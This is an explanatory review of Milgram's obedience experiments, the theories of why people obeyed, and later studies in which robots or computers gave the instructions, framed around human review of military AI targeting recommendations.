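# Obedience to robot and computer authority in Milgram-style experiments

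## Milgram's experiments and what it means to obey a machine

Milgram-style obedience experiments measure how far people will follow instructions that they want to refuse. The American social psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the original series between August 1961 and May 1962, mostly at Yale University. A man in a technician's coat told ordinary citizens to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Since 2013, researchers have rerun or adapted his design with a robot, virtual character or computer program giving the instructions. They want to know whether people obey a machine as they obey a person.

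The question matters in war because some armed forces now use AI systems that recommend people or objects to attack. A human operator reviews each recommendation and approves it, rejects it or carries it out. This review is a weak safeguard if operators find it as hard to refuse a machine as Milgram's participants found it to refuse a scientist. But an operator may also approve a bad target without feeling any conflict, because the recommendation looks right, and an experiment on obedience cannot show how often that happens.

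### The shock experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment on 40 men aged 20 to 50, including postal clerks, high school teachers, salesmen and laborers. They had answered a newspaper advertisement or a letter and thought they were joining a study of memory. Each man met an actor posing as a second volunteer. The two drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who would be the learner, but both slips read "Teacher," so the participant always became the teacher. A biology teacher with a stern manner played the experimenter. He strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, fixed an electrode to his wrist and said that the shocks could hurt badly but would do no lasting damage.

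The teacher then sat down in front of a shock generator with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels began with "Slight Shock" and rose to "Danger: Severe Shock," and the last two switches were marked only "XXX." The generator was fake, but the teacher received one real shock of 45 volts to convince him it worked. He read out a list of word pairs and tested the learner on them. For each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage, press the switch and move up one switch for the next mistake. The learner gave scripted answers, about three wrong for every right one.

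In this version the learner did not speak. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then made no further sound. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. Later versions added vocal protests. In the script from Milgram's 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, the learner grunts at 75 volts, shouts at 120 that the shocks are becoming painful, demands at 150 to leave the experiment, screams by 270 and falls silent after 330. Milgram had learned from pilot sessions that protests were needed to measure the strength of the authority's hold, because without them virtually everyone went untroubled to the highest shock level and had no wish to stop.

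When a teacher hesitated or said that he wanted to stop, the experimenter answered with increasingly firm scripted prods. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on." In the second prod he said that the experiment required the teacher to carry on, and in the third that doing so was "absolutely essential." The fourth and last was "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended. Milgram counted teachers as obedient only if they pressed all 30 switches. The experimenter could not punish a refusal, and the men kept their $4.50 whatever they did. Milgram later suggested that participants felt the second prod, which presents the demand as coming from the experiment rather than a person, as an imperative beyond "any merely human command."

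Of the 40 men, 26 went to 450 volts, and none of the other 14 stopped before 300. Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected about one person in a hundred to go to the end. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered. Fourteen of the 40 laughed nervously, and one had a seizure so violent that Milgram halted the session. In a later version, a man of about fifty, whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi, protested that he was not going to kill the learner and asked who would take responsibility. The experimenter said that he would, and Prozi continued to 450 volts, objecting all the way.

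To test whether the orders caused this behavior or the setting merely allowed people to act on cruelty they already had, Milgram let 40 other participants choose any switch they liked on every trial. Their average shock was below 60 volts. Only two people went past the learner's first loud protest at 150 volts, and one of them reached 450.

### Changing who gives the orders

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and several of them are relevant to what might happen when the authority is a machine. In one, the experimenter gave his first instructions in person, then left the laboratory and gave the rest by telephone. Nine of 40 participants continued to the maximum shock, compared with 26 of 40 in a similar version where he stayed in the room. Some participants assured him that they were raising the voltage but kept pressing the lowest switch. If a participant refused, the experimenter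 could often get them to continue by returning to the room.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), which draws on Milgram's archived notes and data sheets, lists a sister condition in which the experimenter left recorded instructions behind and 15 of 40 participants obeyed. The tape recorder is the closest Milgram came to a machine authority, meaning a machine that gives the instructions, although everyone knew whose voice was on the tape. With groups of 40, the difference between 9 and 15 could be due to chance. Both results suggest that people would obey a program on a screen less than a person in the room. They don't show how much people would obey a robot, which has a body and can stand next to the participant. Researchers call this property embodiment, and several later experiments vary it.

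In another version, the person giving orders had no official authority. The experimenter explained the task without mentioning shock levels, and then a staged telephone call drew him away. An actor posing as another volunteer suggested going up one switch with every mistake. He pressed the participant to follow this plan, and 4 of 20 did so to the end. When the other 16 refused, he offered to give the shocks himself. Nearly all of them protested and five intervened physically, one by lifting the man out of his chair and throwing him into a corner. Milgram concluded that orders from someone without authority "lose all force." He also admitted that the staging was awkward and that the experimenter's authority was still felt in his absence.

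A little-known companion to this version complicates his conclusion. According to Haslam and colleagues, the experimenter authorized the supposed volunteer to choose the shock levels and then left. Eleven of 20 participants obeyed to the end, so an ordinary man with delegated authority was obeyed nearly as often as the experimenter himself. The comparison is rough, with 20 people in each group, but it is the one that matters most for machines, because a robot or program has only the authority that someone higher up assigns it. In an army, that person has more power than any psychologist. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram expected his experimenter to command much less obedience than a general, because the experimenter could neither punish nor reward and a laboratory lacks the urgency of war.

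Participants were also much less likely to obey when experimenters disagreed or fellow participants refused to continue. In one condition, Milgram put two experimenters in identical coats at the same desk, and at 150 volts one told the participant to stop while the other told him to go on. None of the 20 participants reached 450 volts. One had already quit, 18 stopped at the moment of disagreement and one gave one more shock. (Haslam and colleagues count 4 of 20 as fully obedient in this condition because they use a second part of the session, in which participants could continue to 450 volts.) In another condition, two actors posing as fellow teachers refused to continue, one at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only 4 of 40 participants carried on alone to the end.

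Obedience was highest when the participant read out the word pairs while someone else pressed the switches. In that version, 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. An operator who approves a target for others to strike has a role somewhere between this one and the original teacher's. The operator is closer to the harm than the participant who read words aloud, but does not fire the weapon.

Most of these groups had 40 members or fewer, so a comparison of any two is shaky. Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 21 of the conditions, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts would have meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 people in the pool, 323 went to the end, or 43.6 percent. The researchers coded each condition on 14 properties and used logistic regression, a method that estimates the separate effect of each property on a yes-or-no outcome. Eight of them mattered:

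- Obedience was lower when the experimenter left the shock level to the teacher, when two experimenters contradicted each other, when fellow teachers rebelled and when the experimenter was out of the room.
- It was also lower when the learner was physically closer to the teacher, and when he was a friend or relative.
- It was higher when someone else pressed the switch.
- It was higher, oddly, when the person in charge was another volunteer and not a researcher. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this last result is unreliable, because the properties overlap.

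The strongest of the eight factors was whether the experimenter gave explicit directions. When he did, 49 percent of participants gave the maximum shock, compared with 12 percent when he let them choose the shock level. This difference is a reason not to treat every machine output as an order, because many systems only make recommendations, which leave people a choice that the experimenter's explicit directions did not.

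The overall figure of 43.6 percent depends on the mix of conditions Milgram ran, so it is not a natural rate of human obedience. Haslam and colleagues also caution that they had no measure of whether participants believed the shocks were real, and that on the surviving tapes the experimenter often went beyond his four prods.

### What replaced the full procedure

An ethics board would probably reject Milgram's experiment today because it involved deceiving participants and severely distressing many of them, and the experimenter told those who wanted to leave that they had no choice. Elms (2009), Milgram's former research assistant, wrote that institutional review boards had discouraged or prevented other researchers from repeating the work. Miller, in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*, described research on obedient behavior as essentially muted for decades.

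In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the version with the heart complaint on 70 adults but stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. This procedure, which Elms nicknamed "obedience lite," relies on a pattern in Milgram's data. In the comparable condition, 33 of 40 people went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33, or 79 percent, continued to the last switch. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Burger called the tenth switch "something of a 'point of no return.'" He screened out vulnerable volunteers, told the rest several times that they could leave and keep their money, and had a clinical psychologist run the sessions. *Obedience to Authority*, by Uzelac and Yang, reports that 70 percent were willing to go on, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's condition, a difference that could be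 due to chance. People who first watched another participant refuse obeyed just as often, which fits poorly with the strong influence of the two rebels in Milgram's work.

If Milgram's 79 percent still held, Burger's 70 percent would imply that about 55 percent would have gone to 450 volts. This extrapolation is the weak point, because nobody can check it without running the part of the experiment that ethics rules out. The procedure does measure whether people carry on after a victim first asks to be released. *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* (Smith, 2017) reports that Dariusz Doliński and his colleagues used ten switches with 80 people in Poland, and 90 percent pressed them all. A rate that high makes it hard to compare authorities. When almost everyone obeys a human, a robot can hardly get more obedience, and a small sample may hide that it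 gets somewhat less. The robot version of the shock procedure has the same problem.

Much of the research on obedience to machines avoids pain. Some experimenters set a tedious task, such as renaming files, and wait for participants to say they want to stop. Others have a robot or virtual character ask for something embarrassing. These tasks are far easier to defend to an ethics board, but boredom and embarrassment are much weaker reasons to refuse than a man screaming in the next room, so obedience rates from dull tasks are not directly comparable to Milgram's 65 percent.

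Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, instead made the harm real. She recruited volunteers in pairs who took turns giving and receiving mildly painful shocks, set to a level that each person had agreed to bear. In the condition with orders, the person giving the shocks heard 96 instructions through headphones, 64 of them to give a shock, and could press "SHOCK" or "NO SHOCK" each time. The orders were recordings, with background noise added so that they would pass for a live intercom. A video link showed the victim's hand twitch, so nobody had to wonder whether the victim was suffering. Disobedience was hard to study because people rarely refuse. Of about 800 volunteers in Caspar's earlier experiments, 27 had disobeyed, and only 21 of those did so to spare the other person. The shocks were mild, the victim had consented and the roles would soon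 reverse, so participants had less to object to than in Milgram's laboratory.

Another approach is to use a virtual victim and tell participants she isn't real. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) seated 34 people in a virtual reality room and had them give "shocks" to a computer-generated woman. For 23 participants she was visible and audible, and she protested more as the voltage rose. The other 11 received her answers only as text, with no protests. All 11 in the text group gave the full 20 shocks, as did 17 of the 23 who could see and hear her. The other six stopped early, most of them within the last few shocks. Afterward, 12 of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with 1 of the 11. Average heart rate in the group that saw her rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 near the end, while in the text group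 it rose at first and then fell back. Two participants stressed the correct answers as they read them out, to help her.

The samples are small, and five of the 12 who had wanted to stop knew Milgram's work well. Still, the stress measurements are consistent with the participants' answers. They also weaken the argument by Milgram's defenders that his participants' trembling proves they believed in the shocks. Caspar notes that Slater's participants also showed physical stress, even though they knew nobody was being hurt.

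In Slater's experiment, the victim was a machine and the experimenter was a human who sat beside the participant, so it did not test obedience to a machine. The experiment makes it plausible that an artificial figure can exert social pressure on people who know it is artificial. Separate tests were needed to find out whether people would also obey its orders.

### Four things that look like obedience

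A person who does what a machine indicates may be doing one of several things, which researchers do not always distinguish. The following sections classify each experiment by these four terms.

**Obedience** is doing what an authority instructs despite wanting to stop or refuse. For example, a shop worker throws away good food because the manager insists, even though the worker thinks it is wrong. Milgram used the word only for action within a hierarchy, where the person above has a recognized right to direct the person below.

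**Compliance** is doing what someone asks, whether or not they have authority. For example, a train passenger complies by giving up a window seat when a stranger asks for it. The stranger hasn't given an order, and the passenger may not mind moving.

**Reliance on advice** is changing one's judgment because a person or machine recommends otherwise. For example, a driver who had meant to turn left turns right because a navigation app recommends it. The driver is not under the app's orders and has no wish to disobey it, since the app may have data about a traffic jam.

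**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, an office worker might accept every change a spelling checker suggests and send a client a letter with the client's name changed to another word. Relying on a machine can be sensible, since its advice is often right, so the term applies only when the person takes too little care.

Real cases mix these. Pasqual Gino, a water inspector in Milgram's telephone condition, gave every shock up to 450 volts and believed the learner had died. He explained that "Yale knows what's going on," and that if Yale thought it was all right, so did he. That is partly obedience and partly trust in people who seemed to know better. An operator facing a targeting recommendation can be in the same position. One who thinks the target is probably a civilian, but approves the recommendation because a superior expects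 approvals, is obeying. One who drops their doubts because the system is usually accurate is relying on advice, and one who never looks closely enough to have doubts shows automation bias. The obedient operator needs a safe way to refuse, while the other two need better information about when the system is wrong, or more time to check it.

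## Why people obeyed, and what each explanation predicts for a machine

Psychologists still disagree about why so many of Milgram's participants kept giving shocks when they wanted to stop. Some think participants let the experimenter take responsibility. Others think they believed in his research, or that they could not face defying him in person. These explanations lead to different predictions about machine authority, because a machine might represent a research project well enough but is hard to hold responsible and probably easier to defy than a stern man in a technician's coat. The theorists were explaining obedience to humans, so the predictions at the end of this section are this report's inferences from their work.

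### The agentic state

In his 1974 book, Milgram explained obedience by arguing that people can act in two states. In the autonomous state, they direct their own behavior and feel responsible for it. In the agentic state, they see themselves as carrying out another person's wishes and hold that person responsible for what they do. Fred Prozi, who continued to 450 volts after the experimenter accepted responsibility, is nearly a textbook example of the agentic state.

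Milgram also had to explain why people in such distress did not leave. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, describes two parts of his answer. "Binding factors" kept participants from leaving. The payment made them feel they had a contract, the prods pressured them, and each shock was only slightly stronger than the last. "Strain-resolving mechanisms" made the task easier to bear. For example, pressing a switch feels far less violent than hitting someone, and a wall hid the learner. In a 1960 pilot study run by Milgram's students, participants could see the learner through a translucent screen. Some looked away from him before pressing the next switch, and 60 percent of participants gave every shock. Milgram added the wall after this pilot.

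According to Russell, Milgram was looking for a design that would produce as much obedience as possible. A robot that replaces the experimenter also uses a procedure built to keep people going, so high obedience to the robot may be due more to the procedure than to the robot.

If the agentic state explains obedience, obedient participants should put most of the responsibility on the experimenter. Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had obeyed to the end put only slightly more on the experimenter than on themselves, while those who had refused to continue held themselves mainly responsible. Grzyb and Doliński (2025) discuss these ratings in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* and still defend Milgram's explanation. They point out that participants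 gave the ratings afterward, when they had begun to blame themselves, and may have felt differently while giving the shocks. That is possible, but the theory still lacks direct evidence.

Time perception provides a less direct measure than questions about blame. People tend to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when they feel in control of the action. In *Obedience induces agentic shifts* (2024), obeying orders made the interval seem longer. This fits Milgram's idea that people under orders feel that their actions are less their own, although misjudging a fraction of a second is very different from giving up moral responsibility.

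Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, raise a broader objection. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.) Obedience ranged from 0 to 100 percent across Milgram's versions, and they argue that shifts in responsibility cannot explain this range because the versions did not differ in the way that explanation requires. Participants were also most likely to stop when the learner protested most strongly, particularly at 150 volts, so they were not listening only to the experimenter. This objection does not rule out a weaker form of Milgram's theory, in which someone can hear the learner, be distressed and still feel that the decision belongs to somebody else.

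### Engaged followership

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think participants were much more willing than Milgram supposed. In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012), they argue that people may commit atrocities because they identify with an authority who presents vicious acts as virtuous. They call this engaged followership. On their view, Milgram's participants were torn between the experimenter and the learner, and they continued if they identified more with the experimenter, as a representative of science, but stopped if they identified more with the learner, as a fellow member of the public.

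Haslam and Reicher's best-known evidence is the failure of the fourth prod, "You have no other choice, you must go on." It is the only one of the four that is plainly an order; the others are requests or justifications. Participants refused to continue nearly every time Milgram's experimenter used it, and in Burger's replication everyone who heard it refused. Haslam and Reicher explain that a request treats the participant as a partner in the research, while an order sets the experimenter against the participant.

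Anyone who hears the fourth prod has already resisted three others and may be about to quit whatever the experimenter says, which weakens this evidence. Haslam, Reicher and Millard acknowledge this and cite an experiment that gave different prods to different people, in which the fourth prod worked worst. But participants in that experiment sat at home and attributed negative traits to groups of people. Grzyb and Doliński object that these participants harmed nobody, faced no moral dilemma and felt no real pressure. They also think that a polite request from someone in charge can feel like a command, and that the fourth prod fails because it breaks a promise that participants may leave at any time. The argument about the promise fits the modern replications better than the original, since critics have long accused Milgram of denying participants the right to withdraw.

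Haslam, Reicher and Millard restaged the experiment with 14 professional actors to test their theory over the full range of shocks. Each actor developed a character with a film director and then entered the laboratory in character, knowing only that it was a psychology experiment. Seven went through the version with the heart complaint, and the other seven took part in four variants. All 14 went to at least 195 volts. Their average maximum was 301 volts, compared with about 345 in the matching versions of Milgram's experiment. Of the ten who heard the fourth prod, nine stopped at once.

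Afterward, the actors rated how strongly they had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Those who identified more with the experimenter relative to the learner had given stronger shocks, with a correlation of 0.56. This seems to come mostly from identification with the learner, which was correlated with weaker shocks (−0.59). The correlation for identification with the experimenter alone was smaller and not statistically significant (0.36). The sample of 14 is too small to settle which matters more. The actors also gave their ratings after they had obeyed or refused, and someone who has just stopped for the learner's sake will naturally say that they identified with him. In addition, Haslam and Reicher conducted the interviews themselves.

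In an earlier test, outside observers read descriptions of different versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how far each would lead people to identify with the experimenter or the learner. Their estimates correlated with the obedience rates. But Grzyb and Doliński found an exception in the same data. Expert judges expected the version with the heart complaint to make people identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet it produced one of the highest obedience rates.

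The most direct test so far gives the theory little support. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar used Caspar's method with real, mildly painful shocks on 70 people in Ghent, Belgium. They split the participants into two groups by how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I feel strong ties with this experimenter." The groups disobeyed about equally often. The researchers calculated that the data were about five times as likely if identification made no difference as if it did. But even the group that identified less averaged 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the experiment compared moderate identification with strong identification. This leaves open what happens when people do not identify with an authority at all, which may be true of some people who take orders from a robot.

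The same experiment offers weak support for the agentic state. People who felt more responsible disobeyed somewhat more often, as Milgram's theory would suggest, but the simple correlation was no longer significant once Le and Caspar corrected for the number of tests they ran. On average, participants obeyed 76 percent of the instructions and still rated their own responsibility at 71 out of 100, so most of them had evidently not handed it over to the experimenter.

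If people obey because they believe in science, they should obey less when an experiment seems less scientific. *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) varied whether a shock experiment took place at a university and whether it was presented as science or as marketing. Neither change made a significant difference. Defenders of engaged followership could answer that people can identify with a marketing project too, but that would make the theory hard to test. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) used an online task. In the first two studies, participants went further for neuroscience than for social science, which they presumably saw as less typical of science. The third study did not replicate this.

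PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) reports widespread rule-breaking in recordings of Milgram's sessions, based on research led by David Kaposi of the Open University. This raises another difficulty, because it does not look like the behavior of volunteers devoted to an orderly scientific procedure.

A more common but less convincing objection is that engaged followers should have been calm, whereas Milgram's participants sweated and trembled. Haslam, Reicher and Millard expect participants to be torn, because they can identify with the experimenter and the learner at once, and their actors rated their own tension at almost 8 out of 10.

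### Avoiding a confrontation

Milgram noticed a simpler reason for continuing. Participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off in front of the experimenter. Nestar Russell and Raphaël Künstler proposed in 2024 that this dread explains much of the obedience. Someone may think the experiment is wrong and care nothing for its results, and still continue because saying no to the experimenter's face is so unpleasant.

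Künstler compared conditions in which participants could stop without clashing directly with the experimenter with conditions in which they could not. Grzyb and Doliński report that average completion was 11.25 percent when they could and 54.61 percent when they could not. But Milgram had designed the conditions decades earlier for other purposes, and they differ in more than one way. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, for example, participants could quietly press the lowest switch, but his absence may also have weakened their attachment to him and his research. The drop in obedience therefore fits engaged followership too.

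Doliński and Grzyb describe the participant's position as an avoidance-avoidance conflict, a choice between two things the participant would rather avoid, which here are hurting the learner and hurting the experimenter by refusing him. In their experiment, the experimenter and the learner were each either in the participant's room or elsewhere, with 40 participants in each of the four combinations. Participants obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room and less when the learner was.

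Grzyb and Doliński noticed that Milgram's "teachers" never taught anything and only tested and punished. In their version of the 150-volt procedure, 40 "examiners" did the same, while 40 "teachers" first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables. The researchers expected the teachers to feel partly responsible for the learner's mistakes and to be less willing to punish him for them. Thirty-six examiners and 31 teachers went to 150 volts. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), and one of the researchers' analyses favored no difference by about seven to one.

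The experimenter had to prod the teachers significantly more often. Teaching the learner may have made participants more reluctant without making many more of them refuse. The number of prods is therefore worth recording in robot experiments too, since it can differ between groups even when most people in both obey.

### Did participants believe in the shocks?

All these explanations assume that participants thought they might be hurting someone. In 1968, Orne and Holland argued that they probably did not. Participants would have sensed, if only vaguely, that a university would never expose a volunteer to such danger, so it was safe to continue. Many obedient participants said something similar afterward. One, quoted by Russell, reasoned that the researchers would not make trouble for themselves by "giving serious physical damage to a body." Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, has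 since revived the objection with her colleagues. Künstler, Zielinska and Ludwig note in *Revisiting Stanley Milgram's Experiment* (2024) that Milgram's interpretation left out interviews in which participants said the deception had not fooled them.

Milgram replied that 80.1 percent of participants later said they had believed the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real. Those who answered "probably" may have had considerable doubts. But people who have just gone up to 450 volts also have a strong motive to say they never believed the shocks were real. One participant was worried enough to search the obituaries for the learner's name.

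Russell and Gregory have argued that participants did not need to be convinced that the shocks were real. Because a wall hid the learner, participants could not know that he was unharmed, and anyone who continued on a hunch that the shocks were fake was risking another person's safety. Some participants recognized this. In the version where people brought a friend or relative to be the learner, Russell reports, one man told the experimenter that he did not believe the shocks were real. When the experimenter asked why he didn't just continue, then, the man replied, "I can't take that chance."

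This is a good argument that the participants who continued did something wrong, but a weaker one that they were obeying. Someone who is nearly sure the shocks are fake may feel little wish to stop, and would then be acting mainly on trust in Yale.

### Predictions for a machine authority

These explanations can apply only if people accept that the machine has a right to instruct them. *When Humans Obey AI*, a preprint that introduces a questionnaire on the subject, defines obedience to AI as a tendency to see AI systems as legitimate authorities and defer to them. People can fit that definition without wanting to refuse, so a high score on the questionnaire could also reflect reliance on advice.

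If Milgram was right about the agentic state, people should obey a machine less than a human, because nobody can hold a machine to account. A robot's promise to accept responsibility would have done little to reassure Milgram's participant Fred Prozi. But participants may instead hold the researchers who programmed the robot responsible. In that case, obedience should be higher when a researcher openly takes responsibility for the machine than when participants think it acts on its own. Participants who obey should also say, when asked, that the researcher was responsible.

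If people obey because they believe in a project, as engaged followership holds, it should matter little whether a human or a robot gives the orders. A robot may represent science well in a robotics laboratory. But taking orders from a robot could also make participants identify more with the learner, a fellow human, which would reduce obedience. The theory is therefore compatible with people obeying a robot as much as a human or less. A better test would keep the robot the same and vary how worthwhile the project seems. The theory predicts more firmly that "You have no other choice" should work as badly for a robot as it did for Milgram's experimenter.

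If people obey to avoid a confrontation, obedience to a machine should drop sharply. Few people worry about being rude to a program, and it is easier to close a window on a screen than to walk out on a professor. The drop should be smaller with a humanlike robot in the room, if its presence makes refusal feel rude. It should also be smaller when a human researcher is watching, because refusing the robot then means refusing the researcher too.

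Doubt about the shocks could instead lead participants to obey a robot as readily as a person, or more so. They may find it even harder to believe that a university would let a robot electrocute someone, or may assume that a human would step in, and so not take the danger seriously.

Lower obedience to a machine would fit both the agentic state and the confrontation account. Equal obedience would fit engaged followership, but it could also come from doubt that the shocks are real, or from the gradual increase in the shocks, which works the same way whoever gives the orders. Obedience rates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

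| Explanation | Expected obedience to a machine, compared with a human | What should increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic state | Lower | A person who is clearly responsible for the machine |
| Engaged followership | About the same | A project that participants believe in |
| Avoiding a confrontation | Much lower | A humanlike robot in the room, or a human watching |
| Doubt that the harm is real | The same or higher | Trust that the institution would prevent harm |

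## The first robot experimenters and the file-renaming task, 2013 to 2025

In 2013, computer scientists at the University of Manitoba ran one of the first experiments in which a robot played Milgram's experimenter. The robot tried to keep people working at a dull computer task after they had asked to stop, with no learner or shock generator involved. Researchers in Canada and Poland have since repeated the task with other robots. Two of the experiments compared a robot with a human, and more people obeyed the human in both, by 40 percentage points in one and 12 in the other.

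### The University of Manitoba experiment

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, asked participants to change the endings of image file names from ".jpg" to ".png" by hand. The files came in sets of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and participants did not know how many sets there would be. The session lasted up to 80 minutes. *Aye, robot* (2014), a report from the university's news service, UM Today, adds that participants had to sing at different pitches and click repeatedly on an icon.

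As a cover story for the tedious task, the researchers said they were collecting data for machine-learning systems, which need large numbers of examples, and asked each person to supply as much as they could. They also told participants three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough. The spoken version, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, included the words "you are in control."

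The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half the participants and a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall with a childlike voice, for the other half. Both were called "Jim." The robot sat on a desk, looked around the room and gestured with its hands when it urged people on. To explain why a robot was in charge, the researchers said they were helping the engineering department test its artificial intelligence.

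When a participant tried to quit, Jim answered with prods adapted from Milgram's. He began with "Please continue. We need more data," and then said they hadn't collected enough yet. The third prod was "It's essential that you continue," and the last was "The experiment requires that you continue." If the participant gave in and later tried to quit again, the series started over. The session ended early only if the participant still objected after the fourth prod.

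The experiment did not include Milgram's fourth prod, the only direct order in his series, so it could not test engaged followership's prediction that such an order would also fail when a robot gave it.

Two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that they had expected people to follow the man and largely ignore the robot. Instead, 46 percent of participants kept renaming files for the robot until the 80 minutes were up, compared with 86 percent for the man.

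Those percentages are consistent with 12 of 14 people obeying the man and 6 of 13 obeying the robot. On those counts, the difference is barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.046 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). It would not have been significant if one more person had disobeyed the man or one more had obeyed the robot.

Some press coverage played down the gap. UM Today reported both percentages, but its opening line suggested that people will obey robots "as predictably as you would a human." The researchers were more careful in their February 2013 technical report, *Placing robots in positions of authority*, concluding only that people were less obedient to "our particular robot" than to a human. Their laboratory's project page calls the work a preliminary study.

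The caution about the particular robot is justified, because the two Jims differed in much more than whether they were human. The human Jim was a grown man dressed as a scientist, while the robot Jim was smaller than a toddler and had a child's voice. People might also have walked out on a human experimenter with a child's voice. Only the robot group was told that the engineers wanted to test the robot's intelligence. Some participants may have argued with it, or stayed to see what it would do next, because they thought that was the point of the session.

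### How people argued with the robot

According to Young and Cormier, participants tried to negotiate with the robot by proposing compromises and using logic to persuade it. Many reminded it that they were allowed to leave at any time, but continued anyway. This is obedience in the strict sense because they had said they wanted to stop, whereas renaming files for 80 minutes without complaint would only have been compliance.

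Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that participants also complained more crassly to the robot than to the man, sometimes with expletives. They chatted with it more freely too, and asked whether it could dance. Their rudeness fits the view that people obey to avoid a confrontation, because those who don't mind swearing at an experimenter should find it easier to walk out. UM Today joked that the Canadians who stayed perhaps just didn't want to seem rude, which may have been true of some of them.

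After a participant's last refusal, the robot announced that it was notifying the lead researcher that the experiment was over, and several people looked nervous or guilty. One begged the robot not to tell him and apologized, saying, "I didn't want to stop the research." This participant seems to have cared about the research, as engaged followership would predict, and to have feared the lead researcher's disapproval, neither of which requires respect for the robot itself.

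Cormier and colleagues made the same observation more generally, writing that participants may shift the authority from the robot to a person, which means treating the robot as a messenger and obeying whoever sent it. Milgram's participant Pasqual Gino reasoned similarly when he said that Yale knew what was going on.

Other participants said afterward that the robot might have been broken, yet they had carried on. They were unlikely to have been treating its instructions as advice, which people follow because they think it is probably right. A driver who suspects that a navigation app has crashed, for example, stops following its directions. These participants doubted that the robot's instructions made sense but followed them anyway, either because it told them to or because they assumed that the researchers wanted them to.

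Vice also reports that 76 percent regarded the robot as a legitimate authority, although they found it hard to say why. Since only 46 percent obeyed it to the end, at least 30 percent, or roughly four people in a group of about 13, must have accepted its authority and still quit. Accepting a machine's authority is evidently not enough to make people follow its instructions. This is a reason for caution with questionnaires that measure obedience to AI by asking whether people see it as a legitimate authority.

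### The person controlling the robot

A researcher in the next room controlled the robot's speech and movements. This method is called Wizard of Oz, after the story in which a man behind a curtain pretends to be a great wizard. It lets researchers study how people would react to machines that nobody can build yet. But a human was giving the orders, which causes several problems for an experiment on obedience to machines.

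The most obvious problem is that the deception can fail. Vice reports that some Manitoba participants realized somebody was controlling the robot from another room. They were taking instructions from an absent human through the robot, as in Milgram's telephone condition, where obedience dropped sharply.

The method also made the robot worse at arguing. Its controller chose between scripted and improvised replies, and the researchers kept the robot's replies less varied than the man's because they thought people would expect this of a robot. A participant who offered to do one more set and then leave might have got a fitting answer from the man and a stock phrase from the robot. Some of the gap in obedience may therefore come from the quality of the conversation.

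The robot was also slow to respond. To give its controller time to react, the researchers warned participants that it needed "thinking time," and a light on its chest blinked while they waited. Milgram's experimenter could answer a protest at once, but a participant who told the robot "I'd like to stop" had a few seconds to become surer of the decision. The delay may also be one reason people suspected a malfunction.

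Improvised replies are also hard to standardize. The controller knew whether a participant was wavering, and could easily push harder or give up sooner without meaning to. The human experimenter could do the same, as Milgram's did when he went beyond his four prods, so this problem affects both groups, though perhaps not equally.

*Authoritative Robots*, a design study, proposes a way to separate a robot's own authority from that of the people behind it: design a robot that people obey because its abilities seem to deserve respect, without crediting a particular person or organization. The study also notes that the hidden controller must keep the robot's abilities at a suitable level, so that participants do not think it can do more than intended.

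This separation is essential for finding out whether people defer to machines as such. It matters less for understanding obedience to machines at work or in an army, where people know that a machine's authority comes from an employer or a commander. If the Manitoba participants obeyed the robot because a researcher had put it in charge, the result is evidence about how delegated authority works, but it reveals little about robots.

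### A vacuum cleaner and a computer server

If people were less obedient to a small robot with a child's voice because of its body, changing the body should change the result. In *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015) repeated the file-renaming task with a Nao, a Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner), and a machine that looked like a computer server with lights and a speaker. They also varied whether participants thought the robot acted on its own or by remote control.

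Of the 32 participants, 44 percent obeyed. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or its supposed autonomy. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), a longer article, reported that 46 percent obeyed the Nao, 38 percent the disc, 50 percent the server and 86 percent a human.

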